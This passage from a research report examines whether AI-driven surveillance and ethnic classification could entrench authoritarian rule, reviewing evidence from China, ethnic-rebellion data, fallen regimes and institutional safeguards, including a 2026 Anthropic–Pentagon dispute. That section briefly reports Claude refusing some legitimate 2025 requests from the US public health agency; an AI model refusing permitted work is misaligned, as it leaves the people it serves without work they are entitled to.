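| Political prisoners per county per year (average 0.13) | Second | +0.08 to +0.10 |
| Hospital beds | Second | −2.4% |
| Grain production | Second | −4.7% |

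Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties that had the first phase. By one estimate, each county spent about 31 million yuan less on welfare and 29 million more on security than it otherwise would have.

The prisoner figures are more convincing than the spending figures. Xu inferred which prefectures had finished the first phase from a list of about 40 that had won government awards for their work, and police forces that win awards may be getting larger budgets anyway. The second phase had 660 pilot counties and districts spread fairly evenly across the country. In the largest group of these, the number of prisoners had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere before the cameras arrived.

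The increase in prisoners remained when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing. So surveillance seems to have led to more arrests even outside the two regions best known for ethnic repression, which suggests that it can work without ethnic classification.

#### How long the effect lasts

By 2017, the number of political prisoners in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to avoid surveillance. The first explanation would be good for the regime and the second bad, but the data cannot distinguish them.

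Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China more obedient, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. Xu's later experiments, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that both digital surveillance and surveillance by people discourage political participation. Xu expects digital surveillance to meet less resistance because it is less intrusive.

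There is fairly good evidence that digital surveillance helps a government find and deter opponents for several years, but weaker evidence that it helps the government survive. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright report that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average. But a rich and well-organised dictatorship is harder to overthrow and can also more easily afford surveillance, so the technology may not be what kept the survivors in power.

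### Can AI replace people who might refuse orders?

Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of a ruler's agents, although a desk officer can also leak a file or ignore an alert.

However, China has not tried to run its surveillance without people. AI has so far made human agents more productive, but the state still depends on them. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how China has merged digital technology with grassroots organisations. Even Xinjiang's police platform relied on officials to visit people's homes and enter data.

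The most important premise for lock-in is that a regime could survive a mass refusal by its soldiers if machines fought in their place. Nobody has observed this. Even partial automation might help a ruler, since a few thousand operators are easier to pay and watch than a large army, but each operator would have more power to sabotage the system.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that AI would be more obedient. It argues that a regime cannot frighten or imprison a disobedient AI, and that automation would leave many citizens without work and angry at the government. The first point is only partly convincing, because a developer can retrain or switch off a system that misbehaves, if anyone notices in time. The second point is stronger, but angry citizens still have to organise, and surveillance is meant to prevent that.

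### Do group labels make exclusion cheap?

A ruler who wants to reward supporters and punish others needs a way to tell them apart. In 2004, Venezuela's government distributed software called Maisanta that listed several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez. Research that Xu cites found that the earnings of people on the list fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. An ethnic label on a file would let officials discriminate just as easily as this political one.

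Ethnicity is a poor guide to who opposes the government. In Xu's theory, it is the kind of broad information a ruler has before surveillance improves. It can help the ruler direct benefits to a whole group, but not tell that group's radicals from its moderates. Ethnic labels might still save police time by narrowing the search, while putting many harmless people under suspicion.

#### Exclusion and rebellion

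Excluding a group can also create enemies. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, asked nearly a hundred experts to code how much executive power each politically relevant ethnic group held in 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. They then counted the armed conflicts with the government that began in each group's name and caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

| Group's position | Years observed | Conflicts begun | Yearly rate |
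|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares national power | 8,241 | 27 | 0.33% |
| Has regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Has no power, but no targeted discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Faces targeted discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |

The table leaves out groups that controlled the government, because by definition they could not rebel, and groups that had already declared their territory independent. After controlling for income, population, past conflict and other factors, Cederman and colleagues found that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel as groups in government. Groups that had lost power in the previous two years were about five times as likely to rebel as others.

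They also estimate that the odds of rebelling are about 2.3 times as high for an excluded group that makes up 20% of the population as for one that makes up 2%. In a companion study of whole countries, Wimmer, Cederman and Min found more rebellions in states that excluded large parts of their population. But states that divided power among many competing elites had more infighting, so including everyone also has risks.

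Exclusion therefore seems most dangerous for a ruler when the group is large or has recently lost power, and much safer when the group is a small minority long out of power. Uyghurs, for example, are less than 1% of China's population. Even at the highest rate in the table, a group would have about a 24% chance of starting at least one rebellion in 30 years, and many rebellions fail.

These figures may overstate the effect of exclusion, because rulers may discriminate against groups they already expect to rebel. They could also understate the anger it causes, because the data leave out one-sided massacres, and a group would count as peaceful if the government crushed it before it could fight. The data end in 2005, so they do not show whether modern surveillance would have stopped some of these rebellions.

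### Regimes that classified everyone and still fell

The Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa both classified their people thoroughly, but neither regime survived the early 1990s. Rwanda's government lost power in 1994, within about a hundred days of starting the genocide, even though identity cards showed its forces who was Tutsi. Tutsi refugees had founded the army that defeated it, which fits the finding that excluded groups are more likely to rebel.

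Classification may even have made the Soviet Union easier to break up. Each of its republics was home to an official nationality and had its own government, and in 1991 the country split along the republics' borders.

Historians and economists give several other reasons for the Soviet collapse. Guriev's *Gorbachev vs. Deng* reviews the historian Chris Miller's argument that powerful agricultural and industrial lobbies blocked Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and so helped to bankrupt the state. According to Statecraft's *Order of Operations in a Regime Change*, the historian Vladislav Zubok thinks Gorbachev could have kept the union together with better decisions. Caplan argues on Econlib (2010) that Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough to stay in power. In none of these explanations did the regime fall because it knew too little about its citizens.

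Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that these regimes depended on large staffs who could defect, as some did in the Soviet Union's last months. When hardliners tried to seize power from Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the plotters had controlled armed machines, those machines might have carried out the attack.

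The reply works less well for South Africa, where the security forces mostly obeyed the government until the end. The regime's greater weakness was that its economy needed black workers. To remove that dependence, AI would have had to replace miners and factory workers as well as police. The state made more than 17 million arrests or prosecutions under the pass laws, which restricted where black people could live and work, but it could not stop them from moving to the cities, and it abolished the laws in 1986. It also faced strikes, uprisings, sanctions and a debt crisis. In Rwanda, the government lost the war even though many soldiers and militiamen obeyed orders to kill.

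Some past regimes knew everyone's official group and had fairly obedient forces, but still fell for economic or military reasons. This doesn't prove that lock-in is impossible, because none of them had modern AI. The premise that nothing else would bring a regime down therefore depends almost entirely on extrapolation to much more capable AI.

### No study isolates classification

No published study separates the effect of ethnic or religious classification on a regime's survival from the effect of surveillance in general. The Chinese studies measure police technology as a whole. Cederman and colleagues measure exclusion from power, regardless of how the state identified the group's members. Recent work, such as Chen and Zhan's study of obedience, does not separate the two effects either.

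A closer test would compare later unrest and arrests in Chinese cities where police bought software that recognises Uyghurs with those in similar cities where police bought ordinary facial recognition. Researchers would need data on many more purchases than the 12 tenders that IPVM found, and the test would still measure local control, not the survival of the national government.

Measuring regime survival directly would take much longer. Suppose that 4% of dictatorships without such classification fall each year, and that classification lowers the rate to 3%. A study would need about 5,300 years of observations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 30 dictatorships in each group, collecting them would take more than 170 years, even if the two groups were alike in every other way.

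## Institutional record: which safeguards have held

A government worried about its successors can limit what they can do with ethnic or religious data. The test of any such limit is whether it would still work under a hostile government, one that controlled the ministries and the legislature and wanted to use the categories against the people in them. Few limits have been tested this way. Most of the record comes from democracies where one part of the state challenged a limit and another part defended it.

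### Not recording the category

French censuses stopped asking about religion after 1872, so the police had no census list of Jews when Germany occupied northern France in 1940. The occupiers ordered Jews to register, and about 150,000 people in the Paris area did so within weeks. The missing record therefore caused only a short delay, but it let people choose whether to register, and those who didn't were harder to find.

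AI inference removes much of that choice, since a model can classify people who never come forward. But it is still a poor substitute for a register with an ethnicity field, which would list nearly everyone in a small minority. In Argyle and Barber's Florida study, BISG missed almost half of the Asian voters. Better models would miss fewer people and would leave little protection for a group with very distinctive names, such as Lebanon's Armenians.

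Without old labels, the government also cannot easily check the model's guesses, and if someone the model flags denies belonging to the group, the government has no official document showing otherwise.

### Deletion and repeal

In 2002 the United States set up the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS). It required male visitors aged 16 and over from 25 countries, nearly all with Muslim majorities, to be fingerprinted, photographed and interviewed. Nationality served as a proxy for religion. More than 80,000 men already in the country registered. The government began deportation proceedings against over 13,000 of them, but the program led to no known terrorism convictions.

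In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security took all 25 countries off the list but kept the regulation, so a later government could have restarted the programme by naming countries again. Donald Trump won the 2016 election after calling for a ban on Muslims entering the country. The outgoing government then repealed the regulation in December 2016, four weeks before Trump took office.

Trump did not bring NSEERS back. A week after the inauguration he instead banned entry from seven mostly Muslim countries, which required no register. The repeal made NSEERS slower to restart, but it left in place the records officials had already collected and the statute behind the programme. In 2025 the government used that statute to order foreigners of all nationalities to register if they had not already done so.

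New York City prepared more carefully when it began issuing an identity card in 2015 to residents regardless of immigration status. The law let the city destroy its copies of applicants' documents at the end of 2016, partly because councillors feared a less friendly government. After the 2016 election, two state legislators sued to stop the destruction. A judge blocked it for a few months, then ruled for the city in April 2017. By then the city had stopped keeping copies of new applicants' documents.

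The city still had cardholders' names and addresses, but the list alone did not show who was in the country illegally. Many cardholders were citizens, whom the city had attracted with free museum memberships.

Deletion has to come before anyone copies the records, and the resistance members who attacked the Amsterdam registry in 1943 were too late.

### Courts

#### Germany: the census judgment and the search for Muslim students

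In December 1983 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a planned census that many people had threatened to boycott. It accepted most of the questions but struck down a provision that let municipalities use the answers to correct their population registers. The judges derived from the constitution a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who uses their data and for what. Parliament rewrote the law, and the census took place in 1987.

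The right has lasted for more than forty years, but German population registers still record membership of the main churches and some Jewish communities, because the state collects taxes for them.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched for Islamist "sleepers" by ordering universities, registration offices and other bodies to hand over data. They filtered it for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and had links to certain countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, they collected about 5.2 million records and picked out some 11,000 men. The searches are not known to have exposed any sleepers.

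A Moroccan student challenged the search. In 2006 the Constitutional Court, relying on a right it had recognized in 1983, held that police may run such a search only when there is a concrete danger, not because of a general threat. The ruling restricts future searches, but it came more than four years after police had sorted the men by religion.

#### The Netherlands: SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch system that let agencies combine data on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing to flag people for possible fraud. The government had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life, because outsiders could not check how the model worked. The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would unintentionally discriminate against people on low incomes or with a migrant background.

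The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a law that lets certain partnerships of public bodies and private companies pool personal data to fight fraud and organised crime. Critics call the law "Super SyRI". It has more safeguards than SyRI had, which suggests the ruling did some good, but it also lets a wider range of organisations share data.

#### Kenya: Huduma Namba

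In 2019 Kenya registered more than 35 million people for the Huduma Namba, a single number that would link their records at different agencies. The Nubian Rights Forum was among those who sued. Members of Kenya's Nubian minority have long struggled to get identity papers, and they feared the new system would shut them out of public services.

In January 2020 Kenya's High Court banned the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates for the Huduma Namba digital ID scheme, and told the government to put proper rules in place before continuing. The government began issuing cards anyway. In October 2021 another judge held this unlawful because nobody had assessed the risks to people's data. A new government dropped the scheme after the 2022 election, then launched a similar one, Maisha Namba, in 2023. Courts suspended it for a time but later let it go ahead.

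#### How far the rulings went

The judges in these cases objected to how a particular law or programme linked residents' records. They did not prohibit states from linking such records altogether, and each government returned with a revised version. The rulings still constrain a government that respects courts.

A hostile government could replace the judges. Within about a year and a half of winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary's ruling party changed how parliament nominates constitutional judges, cut the Constitutional Court's powers and enlarged the court from 11 members to 15.

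### Technical limits

Keeping data in separate databases prevents an official from casually looking up a person's religion in another agency's file. It did not stop the German police from obtaining such data in 2001, because they could order each holder to send a copy.

A stronger version encrypts the data and divides the key between separate holders. Germany's Luca app required both the venue and the health office to unlock a visitor list. This did not stop police in Mainz from obtaining a list, because both holders cooperated. The app's operator said the health office had apparently simulated an infection so that the venue would release the data.

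More holders would help if they made their decisions independently. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that any three unlock the data, while two reveal nothing. If each holder had a 30% chance of giving in to unlawful pressure, at least three would give in about 16% of the time. If the system required all five shares, the figure would be 0.2%. But a single law could order every holder in the country to comply on the same day, and then the number of shares hardly matters. At least one holder would need to be outside the government's reach, or willing to destroy its share. (Requiring all five also means that losing one share by accident destroys the data.)

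Access logs can expose misuse if somebody outside the agency reads them. Flock, an American company, runs number-plate cameras for police forces, and its software prompts officers to enter a reason for each search. In 2025, 404 Media reported, based on these logs, that local police had made more than 4,000 searches for immigration purposes, some at the request of federal agents. Several towns then restricted access or cancelled their contracts. Under a hostile government, the same searches would be properly authorised, and officials reading the log would see nothing wrong.

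Even governments that want technical limits can fail to put them in place. According to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Biometric Update, the Pentagon's inspector general found that some of the department's biometric systems could not encrypt data, and that staff did not have to certify that they had erased devices before disposing of them. In the defence law for 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to correct both failings, but the department had not published the new rules by the time of the report. Without these safeguards, a lost or sold device can expose the data on it, as happened when German researchers bought one on eBay.

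### Time limits and renewal votes

A power with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to keep it. The US National Security Agency used section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the section several times before leaks exposed the programme. After the leaks, Congress let the section lapse briefly in 2015, then passed a version that banned bulk collection. In March 2020 the section expired altogether because lawmakers could not agree on a renewal.

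Germany's parliament, by contrast, gave the intelligence services new powers for five years in 2002, extended them repeatedly, and made them permanent in 2020.

Egypt is closer to the hostile case. For nearly thirty years, President Hosni Mubarak's party controlled parliament, which renewed the state of emergency whenever it was due to expire. A renewal vote can therefore stop powers from continuing by default and restrain a government without a majority, but it does not restrain one that controls parliament. Requiring opposition votes for renewal could also restrain a government with a modest majority, at least until that government changed the rule.

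### Supplier limits

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department began requiring American firms to get a licence before selling US technology to Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii and other Chinese companies, because of those companies' role in the repression of Uyghurs. Hikvision's revenue nevertheless grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, and The China Project reported in 2023 that Hikvision cameras still used NVIDIA chips. The restrictions probably drove away foreign customers and forced the companies to find other parts, but Chinese police could keep buying from them.

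AI companies' usage rules also set limits. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI prohibited customers from using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race or religion. Their wording is close to that of the EU's ban and leaves much the same gap, because a list of names is not biometric data.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute over surveillance and weapons, not ethnic classification, tested what happens when a powerful customer rejects a usage rule. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

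On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon ordered its own staff to remove them within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

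Hegseth objected that a supplier should not have a veto over the military. He had a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and a supplier's rules can obstruct useful work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the district court pointed out that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier, and it soon did. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed on 1 May to supply its classified networks "for lawful operational use".

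That phrase would not protect an ethnic minority from a government able to change the law. Anthropic's own restriction was also a weak barrier. The district court found that it was purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The restriction mainly caused a change of contract terms to be argued over in public.

The courts have not settled the matter. In August 2026 the district court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. In September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk under a broader law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable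 in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

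#### Open models

A government can avoid these rules by running a small downloaded model on its own computers. Qwen3-0.6B, the model that Dasanaike trained to infer ethnicity from names, has a licence that does not restrict its use. Other open models have licences that forbid some uses, but to enforce them a developer would have to discover the breach and then sue a foreign state.

Supplier limits can therefore deny a hostile government the best models and some technical support, but this will matter less as open models improve.

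### Justifying a system before buying it

A safeguard can also apply before any data exists. Kimery (2026), in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting*, reports that the research institute RAND recommends requiring security agencies to justify their need for biometric, digital identity and AI systems before acquiring them. A hostile government could not inherit a system that its predecessor had never bought. It would approve its own purchases, but building a system from nothing takes time and money.

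Canada requires agencies that automate decisions about individuals to explain a system's risks and benefits, and to consult certain people, from the time they conceive it. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) contrasts this with the American approach, which is mainly to publish a list of AI uses. The 2025 list has 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than the previous one, and most descriptions are a single sentence long. US agencies must consult the public only on uses they class as "high impact", and they apply that label inconsistently.

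The list includes some contentious systems, such as one that checks grant applications for conflict with the administration's ideology. Publishing a list can therefore inform opponents even when a government does not intend to change its policies. But a government that wanted to hide an ethnicity classifier could leave it off the list or describe it as data management.

### The case for capable registers

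Most governments that build registers want to pay benefits, run elections and know who their citizens are. The World Bank says identity systems use biometrics mainly to find people who have registered twice and to confirm that the person claiming a service is the one who registered. During the COVID-19 pandemic it argued that good registers help governments find people who need emergency payments and vaccines. It committed more than $700 million to such systems in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Early research on biometrics’ effectiveness for benefits delivery*.

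An inaccurate register can also endanger minorities. Kenya's voter roll contained an estimated 1.2 million dead people at the time of the 2007 election, and the disputed result set off ethnic violence that killed more than 1,000 people. The roll was not the main cause of the violence, but it made the result harder to defend. Reliable identity documents help minorities because a person who can prove citizenship is harder to expel. The Nubians who sued over the Huduma Namba wanted fair access to documents, not an end to state records about them.

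At least 49 African countries now have a biometric system, and the Atlantic Council's *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa* (2025) warns that governments are increasingly linking electoral and civil records. This gives them vast surveillance powers, and people without basic documents can lose their vote. Stuff, a South African technology site, reports that some people refuse to enrol because they distrust their government. It names Sudan and Ethiopia as states that target people by ethnicity, or by proxies such as surname, address and religion.

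The state has a strong case for a register that counts each person once and lets them prove who they are, but a much weaker case for recording ethnicity or religion in it. Paying a pension or preventing someone from voting twice requires neither, and a statistical office can measure discrimination with data it keeps separately. Officials might still infer a person's ethnicity or religion from their name, which any useful register must contain.

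### Who could undo each safeguard

The times below are rough estimates for a government that controls the ministries and has a majority in the legislature.

| Safeguard | What it stops | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recording the category | Looking up a person's group, though not inferring it | The government, by ordering people to register | Weeks to months |
| Deleting records | Use of old labels | Nobody, if no copies survive; the government can only collect the data again | Months to years |
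| Repealing a programme | A restart by simple order | The government, with a new regulation | Months |
| Court rulings | Programmes with a weak legal basis | The legislature, with a new law or new judges | Months to a few years |
| Separate databases | Casual searches across agencies | Anyone with the power to demand copies | Days to weeks |
| Divided keys | One agency acting alone | Enough key holders acting together, or a law that compels them | Days to months |
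| Access logs | Secret searches by individual officials | Whoever controls the logs | At once |
| Renewal votes | Powers that continue through inertia | A majority in the legislature | One vote |
| Trade restrictions | Some sales of foreign technology | The exporting state, or a buyer who finds another supplier | Months |
| AI companies' usage rules | Open misuse of one company's model | The company, or a customer who switches supplier | About nine weeks for the Pentagon; days with an open model |
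| Justification before purchase | Inheriting a ready-made system | The government, by buying or building one | Months to years |
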